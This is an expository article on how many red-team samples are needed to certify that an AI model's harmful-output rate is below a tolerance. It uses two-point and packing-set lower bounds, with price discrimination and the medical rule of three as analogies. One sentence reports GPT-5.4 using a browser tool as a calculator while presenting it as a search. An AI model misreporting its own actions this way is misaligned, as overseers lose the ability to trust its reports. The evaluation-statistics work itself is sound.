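# How many red-team samples it takes to certify a rare failure rate: what packing-set lower bounds say

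## Certifying a low failure rate, and what a lower bound tells us

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that draw harmful output from an AI model, such as working instructions for a weapon or a convincing fraudulent email. Developers do it before releasing a model to find faults to repair. Many also want to use the results to estimate how often the model produces harmful output. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and finds no harmful output. Can the developer conclude that harmful output is rare, and if so, how rare?

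Passing 3,000 tests without a failure doesn't show that a model never fails. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass 3,000 independent tests about 74% of the time. If every test is an independent random draw from real use, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails at most about once in 1,000 uses. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how heavily people use the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million, which still produces about one harmful output a day. If it failed on one in 1,000, it would produce about 1,000 a day.

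Statisticians can sometimes prove that no analysis of the same 3,000 tests could support a much stronger claim. Such proofs need exact definitions of what the tester wants and what the tester already knows.

### The terms of a certificate

The failure rate, p, is the probability that the model gives a harmful output on an input drawn from the deployment distribution, which is the distribution of inputs it receives in real use. If that distribution changes, p can change even when the model stays the same. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the attack success rate, the share of red-team attacks that succeed, estimates a quantity that has no meaning until the tester specifies which harmful requests count, how often each occurs and under what conditions the attacker works. This rate also depends on the judge, the person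 or model that labels each output harmful or harmless.

Some researchers fix a prompt and measure how often the model's random choice of words leads to harm. Angell and colleagues did this for five open models, using 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When they took one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. Neither number is a failure rate in the sense used here, because neither is weighted by how often real users send such requests.

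A company with its own traffic can sample from something close to the deployment distribution. The method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a new one. The technical paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 1.3 million conversations. It excluded business customers, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file, so even this sample covers only part of real use.

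A certificate states, based on test results, that the failure rate is at most some tolerance, p0. In the opening example, the tolerance is one in 1,000. Statistics cannot determine what the tolerance should be. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that a public authority should fix both the tolerance and the range of inputs before testing begins, and it found no major AI regulation or framework that sets such a tolerance. In aviation, by contrast, a flight-control function may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation.

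Tests are random, so a bad model will sometimes have a lucky run. The false certification probability, alpha, is the largest chance that a model whose failure rate exceeds the tolerance still gets the certificate. Take the rule "certify at one in 1,000 if 3,000 independent tests show no failure":

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean run of 3,000 | Is the certificate true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | No |
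| 1 in 1,000 | 5.0% | Just |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | Yes |

Every model above the tolerance has less than a 5% chance of passing, so alpha is 5%. The chance that a certified model meets the tolerance also depends on how many bad models developers submit, so it need not be 95%. The table also shows that the rule can reject good models: one that fails once in 2,000 uses meets the tolerance but is denied a certificate nearly four times in five.

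This arithmetic assumes passive sampling, meaning independent draws from a distribution that the tester fixes in advance. Red-teamers usually sample adaptively instead, choosing each test based on earlier results. When they notice a weakness in an answer, they probe it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this ability to adapt to the system as a key advantage of red-teaming over fixed benchmarks. But 3,000 prompts chosen adaptively are not 3,000 independent draws from real use.

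### Finding, estimating and certifying

Engineers who test cars and aircraft have long distinguished searching for a failure from measuring its probability. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the search falsification. The tester looks for any disturbance that makes the system violate its specification, and one example is enough. Ordinary red-teaming is falsification. It shows that a model can fail and how, but the methods that find failures quickly also make the results unreliable as a measure of how often the model fails. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, explain that automated red-teaming shifts its prompts towards those that succeed, so the share of failures in the test no longer corresponds to the probability of failure under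 any distribution chosen beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly where the red team had little access or few resources.

An estimate is a best figure for p. Estimates can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a case that matters. OpenAI reports that its forecasts of how often its models would misbehave after release had a median error of a factor of 1.5. But for one behaviour in GPT-5.4, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences between the simulation and the live product, which a larger sample would not have removed.

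Estimates of a failure rate are least reliable when testing finds no failures. After 3,000 clean tests, the usual best estimate is exactly zero, which nobody should believe. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine and reliability engineering, where specialists recommend an upper confidence bound for events that have not yet happened. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object on similar grounds to several earlier estimates of how often language models produce harm, because those estimates have no guarantee of accuracy and so cannot serve as certificates.

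Certifying requires less than estimating in that the tester needs to know only whether p is above or below the tolerance. A model certified at one in 1,000 may well fail only once in a million uses. But certifying also requires more, because the guarantee has to hold for every model above the tolerance, including the one on which the method performs worst. Certifying a model often takes far fewer tests than showing that it is safer than another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to certify a rate of one in 100 with a 5% false certification probability, while detecting that a new model has halved a failure rate of one in 100, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 3,679 tests on each of the two models.

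A large test can certify a low failure rate without finding the failure. OpenAI notes that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a run of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. If the million conversations were drawn independently from the deployment distribution and none showed a failure, they would certify a failure rate below about three in a million. That bound would be correct, since the true rate is one in ten million, but users could still encounter the failure.

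### Upper and lower bounds on the number of tests

An upper bound on sample size means that some particular method works with n samples, so producing such a method is enough to prove the bound. For example, the clean-run rule in the table shows that 3,000 tests suffice for a tolerance of one in 1,000 and an alpha of 5%. It doesn't rule out a better method that needs only 300.

A lower bound means that no method, including those nobody has invented yet, works with fewer than a certain number of samples. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call such results "algorithm-independent" and note that they show how close an existing method is to the best possible one, and so how much room there is for improvement. If the upper and lower bounds nearly meet, no new method can do much better under the same assumptions.

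A lower bound on the number of tests has to assume that a certification method seldom certifies a bad model and has a reasonable chance of certifying a sufficiently good one. Without the second requirement, the bound would be zero, because a rule that never issues a certificate has a false certification probability of zero and needs no tests. The number of tests depends heavily on how good a model must be to count as sufficiently good.

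Most lower bounds of this sort are minimax bounds. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe the idea, which goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1940s, in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*. Each method is judged by its error on the case in a stated class where it does worst, and the minimax value is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. A minimax lower bound is an amount of error that every method must incur on at least one case in the class. Judging methods by their worst case keeps lucky guesses from counting. A tester who announces "one in 5,000" without running a single test is exactly right about a model that fails once in 5,000 uses, but wrong about models with other failure rates.

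The bound applies to the worst case, which may not be the model being tested. A tester with trustworthy prior knowledge could instead take the Bayesian approach and average over plausible models. This might require fewer samples, but the conclusion would be only as reliable as the prior.

A minimax bound is meaningful only once the class of possible models is specified, and enlarging that class can make the worst case harder but never easier. Suppose the tester knows that the model fails either half the time or once in a million uses. Ten tests are almost always enough to tell which, since a model that fails half the time passes all ten with probability 1 in 1,024. If the failure rate can instead be anything between zero and one, the class includes a model that fails once in 1,000 uses and another that fails once in 1,001, and no realistic number of tests can distinguish them.

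The number of runs needed depends just as much on what the tester may examine. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers ordinary computer programs and a tolerance of one failure in a billion runs. With sampling alone, certification takes about three billion clean runs. But if a mathematical proof shows that the program is correct on all inputs except a region that real use hits less than once in a billion times, the tester needs no runs. The lower bound for sampling no longer applies, because it covers a class that includes programs that fail often, and the proof rules those out. For now, such a proof is unlikely for language models, since Levy and Perl describe exact verification as intractable for neural networks of more than a few thousand neurons.

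### Telling two models apart

The proofs depend on how hard it is to distinguish one possible model from another by their outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence that one observation provides for one distribution against another.

Take a coin that is in truth fair, and a rival theory that it lands heads 60% of the time. A head is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 times as likely on the true account as on the rival one, so it counts slightly against fairness. A tail is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as likely, and counts for it. Logarithms turn these multiplications into sums: −0.182 for a head and +0.223 for a tail. A fair coin shows each half the time, and the average comes to 0.0204 per toss. That is the KL divergence of the fair coin from the biased one. For distributions P and Q in general,

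KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. For independent observations the evidence adds up, so 100 tosses give 2.04 on average, which corresponds to odds of between seven and eight to one in favour of the fair coin. Had the rival theory been 90% heads, four tosses would have given as much. The order of the two distributions matters: if the coin really does land heads 90% of the time, each toss yields 0.368 on average against fairness, whereas a fair coin yields 0.511 against the 90% theory.

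A safety test under passive sampling is also a coin toss, with a coin that rarely lands on "harmful". Suppose the true failure rate is one in 2,000 and the rival theory puts it at one in 1,000. The KL divergence is then about 0.00015 per test. Although one rate is twice the other, the tester would need some 13,300 tests to collect as much evidence as 100 tosses gave for the first pair of coins. This is because nearly every test ends in a harmless output, which is almost equally likely under both theories.

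Le Cam's two-point method turns this into a lower bound. We choose two hypotheses that call for different answers, such as a model that deserves the certificate and one that does not, but that are so close together that n tests produce almost the same data from either. Any rule must then treat the two almost alike, so it will often be wrong about at least one.

A packing set extends the idea to many hypotheses, whose correct answers are all at least a fixed distance apart. An answer within half that distance of the truth would identify the true hypothesis, so no method can be that accurate if the data contain too little information to identify it. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the chance of picking the wrong hypothesis. Scarlett and Cevher call choosing the set something of an art, because its members must be close enough to be hard to tell apart, but far enough apart that picking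 the wrong one causes a large error.

Economists have applied the packing-set argument to pricing. Xie, Zhu and Shishkin (2025), in *On the limitations of data-based price discrimination*, study a seller who must set prices from a sample of buyers. The first version of their paper, *Data-based price discrimination* (2022), gives lower bounds on the revenue that any such pricing rule loses in the worst case. Does the same argument limit the certification of a rare failure rate, or does comparing two hypotheses already give the whole limit? And does a red team need fewer tests if it chooses each prompt in light of earlier answers? Chen and colleagues explain that the classical proofs do not settle the second question by themselves, because once a tester picks the next observation, the information in the data depends on those choices.

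## How packing sets limit pricing from data

Xie and colleagues prove limits for two versions of the same pricing problem. When the seller charges everyone a single price, comparing two hypotheses is enough for the proof. When the price depends on a characteristic of the buyer, the proof requires a packing set. Both limits concern the revenue a seller loses by choosing a bad price, not the error in estimating a rate, so neither carries over directly to failure rates.

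### The seller's problem

A seller offers an item at a fixed price. Each buyer has a valuation between 0 and 1, which is the most they would pay, and buys if the price is no higher than that. Revenue per buyer is the price times the probability of a sale. If valuations are uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, a price of p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p). The best price is 0.50, which earns 0.25. A price of 0.40 or 0.60 earns 0.24, a loss of 0.01.

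The seller in the paper does not know the distribution of valuations and sees only a sample of n buyers' valuations, drawn independently from the population that will face the price. This is passive sampling, and it tells the seller more than a shop usually learns, which is only whether a customer bought. The natural method, which economists call empirical revenue maximisation, is to charge the price that would have earned the most from the sample. If five buyers have valuations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a price of 0.4 sells to four of them and brings in 1.6, more than any other price.

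Many sellers also know something about each buyer. Casinos, for instance, score customers by their average daily win. Charging different prices to buyers with different scores is called third-degree price discrimination. A seller who knew the true distribution could never earn less by doing this, because they could still charge everyone the same price. A seller with only a sample has to work out the best price for every possible score, including scores that no buyer in the sample had.

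Xie and colleagues propose cutting the range of scores into K equal intervals and running empirical revenue maximisation separately in each. Wide intervals give different buyers the same price, which loses revenue of order 1/K² (that is, up to a constant factor that does not depend on the sample size). Narrow intervals contain few buyers each, and the extra random error loses revenue of order (K/n)^(2/3). The two losses balance when K is of order n^(1/4), and the total loss is then of order n^(−1/2). For 10,000 buyers, this suggests about ten intervals of 1,000 buyers.

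### The loss that no pricing rule avoids

A cleverer rule might lose less. The paper limits how much less with minimax bounds, which here concern the smallest worst-case loss that any rule can achieve over a class of distributions:

inf over rules, sup over distributions F in the class, of [ best revenue under F − expected revenue of the rule under F ].

The class includes only distributions of valuations whose density has a limited slope, so the density can't jump. The revenue curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a second derivative of at most −C\* for some positive constant C\*, so there is one best price and revenue falls on either side of it. That price must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Where prices depend on a characteristic, the distribution of valuations must also change smoothly with that characteristic, and no part of the characteristic's range may be extremely rare or extremely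 common among buyers.

These restrictions help the seller, so a lower bound that holds under them is more convincing. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* (Guo, Huang and Zhang, 2019) collects and extends bounds showing that, for arbitrary valuations between 0 and 1, keeping the loss below ε takes order ε^(−2) samples, up to logarithmic factors, even with a single buyer and a single price.

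Within the smoother class, every single-price rule loses revenue of order n^(−2/3) on at least one distribution, and every characteristic-based rule loses order n^(−1/2). Empirical revenue maximisation achieves both rates, so a more sophisticated rule can improve on it only by a constant factor. Turning the rates into sample sizes, a seller who wants to lose at most L needs order L^(−3/2) buyers for a single price and order L^(−2) for characteristic-based prices:

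| Revenue loss allowed | Buyers needed, single price | Buyers needed, price for each characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.005 | 2,800 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |

The table sets the unknown constants to one, so it shows how fast the requirement grows but not the actual thresholds. Xie and colleagues say existing techniques cannot supply useful values for the constants.

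The difference between the columns matters in practice. The paper compared a single price with separate prices based on feedback ratings, using data on 1,203 eBay bidders for a handheld computer. With small samples the single price earned more, even though separate prices would have earned at least as much for a seller who knew the true distribution. Separate prices earned more once the samples were large enough.

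### Building and using the packing set

The proof for characteristic-based prices starts from a distribution in which valuations are uniform whatever the characteristic's value, so the best price is 0.50 for everyone. Xie and colleagues then construct many distributions that differ slightly from this one.

They cut the characteristic's range, which also runs from 0 to 1, into m equal cells. In each cell they either leave the uniform density alone or add a small bump. A string α of m zeros and ones records these choices, and the density of valuations y among buyers with characteristic x becomes

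f_α(y|x) = 1 + (a/m) Σ_j α_j φ_Y(m(y − 1/2)) φ_X(mx − (j − 1)),

where a is a constant and the sum runs over the cells. The function φ_Y adds buyers whose valuations are within 1/m of 0.50 and removes equally many whose valuations are a little higher, between 0.50 + 1/m and 0.50 + 3/m. The function φ_X applies this change in the first half of the cell and the opposite change in the second half. Over a whole cell the two halves cancel. The pooled valuations stay exactly uniform, and a seller who ignored the characteristic would see no trace of the pattern.

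Where a bump adds buyers with valuations close to 0.50, a small price cut wins more sales than it would without the bump, so the best price falls by an amount of order 1/m. The best price rises in the other half of the cell.

With 10,000 buyers, ten cells and a = 1, half a cell holds about 500 buyers, and without a bump about 100 of them would have valuations between 0.40 and 0.60. The bump changes the expected number to 103 in one half of the cell and 97 in the other, but each count varies randomly by about 9. Even the best test for a bump in a single cell would be wrong about one time in three. Yet where the bump is strongest, it moves the best price from 0.50 to about 0.48. Charging 0.50 there costs about 0.0006 per buyer, well below n^(−1/2) = 0.01, so the constant in the lower bound may be small.

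With m cells there are 2^m patterns, but many are nearly the same. The best prices for two patterns that differ in only one cell are almost identical, so a seller who confuses them loses very little. The proof therefore needs a collection of patterns in which every pair differs in many cells. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a result from coding theory, guarantees that for m of at least 8 there are at least 2^(m/8) patterns, any two of which differ in at least m/8 cells. With 80 cells there are about 10^24 patterns, and the bound guarantees a collection of at least 1,024 in which every pair differs in ten or more cells.

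The best-price curves for these patterns form the packing set. In a cell where two patterns differ, their best prices differ by order 1/m over a fixed fraction of the cell, so the squared price difference integrated over the cell is of order 1/m³. Any two patterns differ in at least m/8 cells, so the total is at least of order 1/m², and the root-mean-square distance between their curves is at least of order 1/m.

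The seller can confuse two patterns only if the KL divergence between them is small. Each bump has a height of order 1/m and extends about 1/m in both valuation and the characteristic, so it covers an area of order 1/m². Because a bump removes as many buyers as it adds, its contribution to the divergence depends on the square of its height, and each cell contributes order 1/m² × 1/m² = 1/m⁴. Two patterns differ in at most m cells, so the divergence is at most of order 1/m³ for one buyer and n/m³ for n buyers.

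Suppose now that the true pattern is equally likely to be any of the M patterns in the collection. Fano's inequality gives

P(wrong pattern) ≥ 1 − (D + ln 2) / ln M,

where D is the average KL divergence between pairs of patterns, counted over the whole sample. Scarlett and Cevher describe ln M as the uncertainty before anyone sees the data. To identify the pattern reliably, the data have to remove nearly all of it. Since M is at least 2^(m/8), ln M is at least about 0.087m.

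D is of order n/m³ and ln M is of order m, so D/ln M is of order n/m⁴. Choosing m = c·n^(1/4) makes this ratio a constant, and a large enough c makes the whole fraction less than one half. Any method of identifying the pattern then fails at least half the time.

This forces the seller to misprice, because a price curve within half the minimum separation of the true one would have identified the pattern. So at least half the time the seller's prices are wrong by order 1/m, and the average squared price error is of order 1/m², or n^(−1/2). Because the revenue curve bends downwards, lost revenue is at least a constant times the squared price error. With uniform valuations, for example, the loss from charging p is exactly (p − 0.50)². The seller therefore cannot avoid a loss of order n^(−1/2).

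Reducing the number of cells, m, makes the bumps larger, so missing them loses more revenue, but it also makes them easier to detect from the sample. The strongest bound therefore comes from the smallest m at which the patterns still can't be detected.

Fano's inequality uses the logarithm of the number of patterns, M, and the proof shows that ln M is of order n^(1/4). The paper's own summaries are imprecise about this. The published summary gives M as 2^(n^(1/4)), omitting a constant in the exponent. An earlier version, Xie, Zhu and Shishkin (2023), *Information-theoretic limitations of data-based price discrimination*, gives M itself as only of order n^(1/4). If that were right, ln M would grow no faster than ln n, evidence of order n^(1/4) would soon exceed it, and the inequality would give no bound.

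### One price needs only two distributions

This form of Fano's inequality gives no useful bound for two hypotheses. Scarlett and Cevher point out that with M = 2, the term ln 2 / ln M already equals one, so the lower bound on the error is zero or less. For a single price, Xie and colleagues use Le Cam's two-point method instead.

One of the two distributions is uniform. The other has a single bump near 0.50, the same for all buyers, with height and width both of order h. The best prices under the two distributions differ by order h. The evidence per buyer is again the squared height times the width, which here is h³. If h is of order n^(−1/3), the sample provides only a constant amount of evidence, and the seller will often price for the wrong distribution. The price error is then of order n^(−1/3), and the lost revenue of order n^(−2/3).

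*Making the Most of Your Samples* (Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, 2014) had already used two distributions in this way. It constructs pairs for which no price is nearly optimal under both.

Xie and colleagues again need only two distributions, not a packing set, to show that the loss from characteristic-based pricing shrinks more slowly at any one value of the characteristic. The bump is now of size h in the characteristic as well as in valuation, so the evidence per buyer falls to h⁴. A bump with h of order n^(−1/4) goes undetected, and the loss at that value is of order n^(−1/2). But this bump affects only buyers in a strip of width n^(−1/4), so the loss averaged over all buyers is only of order n^(−3/4). For 10,000 buyers, that is 0.001 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. The packing set covers the whole range of the characteristic with bumps, so the seller has many separate things to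 learn and makes mistakes in many places at once.

A similar limit holds for auctions. Guo and colleagues give each of many bidders one of two nearly identical valuation distributions, and the number of samples the seller needs grows in proportion to the number of bidders. The same construction can apply to a tester who has to certify many failure rates at once.

In all these proofs, the bumps in the hard distributions shrink as the sample size n grows, so a distribution that is hard to price with data from 1,000 buyers will not be hard with data from a million. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly the loss falls when the distribution stays fixed as n grows. If valuations come in discrete steps, such as whole cents, and some finite price is best, the loss can fall almost exponentially. Without the discrete steps, the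 guaranteed rate is roughly n^(−1/2).

The minimax bounds still hold despite these results. The constants in these results depend on the unknown distribution, so a seller with 10,000 buyers cannot tell whether the rapid decline has begun. A safety tester has the same problem, since a certificate has to be reliable at the number of tests actually run.

The results so far also assume that the seller does not influence the sample. Lower bounds for sellers who change the price from one buyer to the next need separate proofs, such as the one in *Minimax-Optimal Semiparametric Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Multimodal Revenue* (2026).

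### Revenue lost and revenue estimated

These theorems limit how well a seller can choose a price from data, not how precisely the seller can estimate revenue. A seller can choose an almost perfect price with only a rough idea of the revenue it will bring.

Huang and colleagues show that finding a near-optimal price can take far fewer samples than estimating the revenue from a given price. Their result covers distributions with a monotone hazard rate, such as the uniform and exponential. In these distributions, as the price rises, the share of remaining buyers who would drop out at the next small increase never falls. Earning at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible revenue takes order ε^(−3/2) samples, up to a logarithmic factor, while estimating the revenue from one fixed price to within a fraction ε takes about ε^(−2). For ε of 1%, that is 1,000 samples against 10,000, ignoring constants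 and the logarithmic factor.

One reason is that revenue changes slowly near the best price, so a fairly large pricing error loses little revenue. With uniform valuations, charging 0.55 instead of the optimal 0.50 loses only 1%.

The other reason is that the seller compares prices on the same sample, so much of the error cancels. Suppose 1,000 buyers have uniform valuations. The estimated revenue has a standard error of 0.0079 at a price of 0.50, about 3% of the true revenue, and 0.0087 at a price of 0.55. If the two errors were independent, the difference between the estimates would have a standard error of 0.012. But a sample with unusually few high valuations lowers both estimates together, so the actual standard error is 0.0037. The seller can therefore rank the prices much more accurately than the individual standard errors suggest.

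Unlike a seller setting a price, a tester who certifies a failure rate compares one estimate with a fixed tolerance, so there is no second estimate whose error could cancel the first. Using the ε^(−3/2) rate from pricing would therefore understate how many samples precise estimation needs. Characteristic-based pricing does take order L^(−2) buyers, similar to the requirement for estimation, but only because the seller must learn a whole curve of prices. Estimation takes order ε^(−2) samples even when there is only one probability to learn.

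Huang and colleagues prove that near-optimal pricing takes order ε^(−3) samples for the wider class of regular distributions, so pricing is not always the easier task. The revenue curve of a regular distribution may have no pronounced peak, and its best price may rarely produce a sale.

### From sales to failures

Revenue at a posted price is the price times the probability of a sale. The seller knows the price, so estimating revenue means estimating that probability from independent trials that each end in a sale or no sale. A tester estimating a failure rate has the same problem, with harmful outputs in place of sales. Huang and colleagues take their ε^(−2) requirement from the standard result that any method needs order ε^(−2) tosses to tell whether a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 − ε or 1/2 + ε.

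Harmful outputs are much rarer than heads, but the same paper also covers rare sales. If a few buyers would pay an enormous amount, the best price might be one that hardly anyone accepts. The paper only requires the seller to earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best revenue from prices that sell with probability at least δ. This takes order 1/(δε²) samples.

The proof again uses two distributions, and valuations may now exceed 1. With δ = 1/1,000, a buyer under either distribution values the item at 1 with probability 998/1,000, and otherwise at 2 or 1,000. The valuation of 1,000 has probability (1 + 3ε)/1,000 in one distribution and (1 − 3ε)/1,000 in the other. A price of 1 always sells and earns 1. A price of 1,000 earns 1 + 3ε on average under the first distribution and 1 − 3ε under the second.

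To choose between these prices, the seller must find out whether a rare event happens slightly more or slightly less often than once in 1,000. Only about two buyers in 1,000 provide any evidence, and each of those provides an amount of order ε². The KL divergence per buyer is therefore of order δε², so the seller needs order 1/(δε²) buyers to choose reliably.

For an event with a probability of one in 1,000 and a precision of 10%, 1/(δε²) is 100,000. The constants in the proof are loose, so it guarantees only that the seller needs some hundreds of samples, but a direct calculation supports the larger figure. An estimate based on k failures has a standard error of about 1/√k of its value. A standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100,000 tests at a rate of one in 1,000.

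A certificate can require much less precision. If the tester only has to distinguish failure rates that differ by a fixed factor, such as one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, then ε no longer shrinks and the number of tests required is of order 1/δ. For a tolerance of one in 1,000, that means thousands of tests, consistent with the 3,000 clean tests in the opening example.

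## A single failure rate needs only two hypotheses

For a single overall failure rate under passive sampling, comparing two models gives a lower bound close to the number of tests needed. With a tolerance of one in 1,000, the comparison shows that every certification rule needs close to 3,000 tests, even if the model under test never fails. The clean-run rule from the opening example needs almost exactly that many. Certifying a model that occasionally fails takes many more tests, and two hypotheses are again enough to prove this.

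### The proof

A tester runs n independent tests and then decides whether to certify that the failure rate is at most p0. The tester can use any decision rule, including a randomized one, as long as it certifies a model whose failure rate exceeds p0 with probability at most α. The rule must also certify a flawless model, which never gives a harmful output, with probability at least 1 − β, so β is the highest allowed chance of refusing a flawless model.

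Let model A be flawless. Model B behaves like A, except that it gives a harmful output on a random fraction p of its uses, where p is slightly above p0.

1. Model A can only produce clean records. The rule must therefore certify, on those records, with probability at least 1 − β.
2. Model B passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. When it passes them all, its record looks just like one of A's, so the rule again certifies with probability at least 1 − β.
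3. Model B therefore gets the certificate with probability at least (1 − β)(1 − p)^n, and this may not exceed α.

Since the argument holds for every p above p0, it also holds in the limit:

(1 − β)(1 − p0)^n ≤ α, and so n ≥ ln((1 − β)/α) / (−ln(1 − p0)).

When the tolerance p0 is small, −ln(1 − p0) is almost equal to p0, so the bound is roughly ln((1 − β)/α) divided by p0. With p0 = 1/1,000 and both error probabilities at 5%, the bound is 2,943 tests. A tester willing to reject a flawless model half the time would still need 2,302.

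The proof holds even if the tester reads each output in full, not only the judge's label, because B's harmless outputs are the same as A's and give no sign of the harmful ones. To use fewer tests, the tester would have to assume some link between harmless and harmful outputs, for example that a model capable of harmful outputs also produces near misses.

### The zero-failure test

The clean-run rule, or zero-failure test, certifies a model if none of n tests fails. A flawless model always passes. A model whose failure rate exceeds the tolerance p0 passes with probability less than (1 − p0)^n, so the tester needs the smallest n for which this bound is at most α.

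| Tolerance | Any rule, α = β = 5%: at least | Zero-failure test, α = 5% | Zero-failure test, α = 1% | Zero-failure test, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 293 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,943 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,443 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 294,443 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 690,773 |

At α = 5%, the zero-failure test is within about 2% of the lower bound. The gap exists because the bound allows a rule to refuse 5% of flawless models, while the zero-failure test refuses none. A tester could close it by running 2,943 tests and refusing a random 5% of clean records, but there is no practical reason to do so.

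A stricter tolerance adds far more tests than a stricter α. Making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the number of tests by ten, while doing the same to α adds only about 2,300 tests at a tolerance of one in 1,000.

Doctors know the 5% case as the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n patients has had a complication, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. The 3 is rounded from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no major blood vessel injuries. The upper limits for those series ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The rule slightly overstates the limit. For 20 patients it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

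Another of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples shows how little a short record without failures can establish. An old contrast agent is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent, so the record doesn't prove that the new one is as safe. Lowering the bound to the old agent's rate would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

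Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, get a very different figure from the same 167 patients. Their prior distribution has the old agent's risk as its average and gives a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. With no reactions observed, that 95% limit falls to 0.11%. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because a Bayesian limit carries no guarantee that holds for every possible risk. If a regulator used this method to certify that an agent's risk is below 0.15%, an agent with a risk just above 0.15% would cause no reactions in 167 patients, and so be certified, 78% of the time.

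Even the priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance give different limits. Winkler and colleagues tried a family of them, and the 95% limit ranged from nearly zero to 1.8%.

Using the 3/n bound as an estimate is also risky, because a cautious figure for a test's errors can make a disease look less likely. One of the three authors had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. With that figure and a prevalence of one in 250,000, the girl's chance of having the disorder comes to 1.8%. With the authors' own estimate of the false-positive rate, it comes to 5.3%.

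*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying bounds also gives a result that is too pessimistic. Suppose harm requires both a model and a separate filter to fail, the two fail independently, and each has passed all 3,000 of its tests. Multiplying their bounds gives a joint failure rate of at most one in a million. But if both failure rates were one in 1,000, the chance of both passing every test would be only 1 in 400. Calculating the bound on the joint rate directly, at 95% confidence, gives one in four million.

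### When some tests fail

The zero-failure test no longer applies once a failure occurs. The usual generalisation is the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). Its upper limit after k failures in n tests is the failure rate p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is exactly α. At any higher rate, a result this good would be less likely. When k = 0, the condition becomes (1 − p)^n = α, the same equation as in the zero-failure test.

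If 3,000 tests produce one failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 630. With two failures it is about one in 480, and with five, about one in 285. Certifying a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 4,740 tests if the tester allows one failure and about 6,290 if the tester allows two. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing. Extending a run to 4,742 tests only after seeing one failure in the first 2,995 raises the probability of false certification from 5% to 7.6%.

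Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval by default, with half of α on each side. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the upper limit of this interval after n samples with no failures as 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). At 95% confidence that is about 3.7/n, so a tester who uses it in a certificate makes a weaker claim than the data support.

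Statisticians disagree about whether the Clopper–Pearson guarantee justifies a wider interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) call the two-sided interval "wastefully conservative" in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, because it often contains the true rate more than 95% of the time. They make an exception for users who insist on at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. A certificate needs that guarantee, and Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason.

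The textbook alternative, an interval based on the normal distribution, is unsafe for rare failures. If a sample contains no failures, the interval runs from zero to zero. Brown and colleagues found that when the true rate is one in 200, a nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time for a sample of 591, but only 79.2% of the time for 592.

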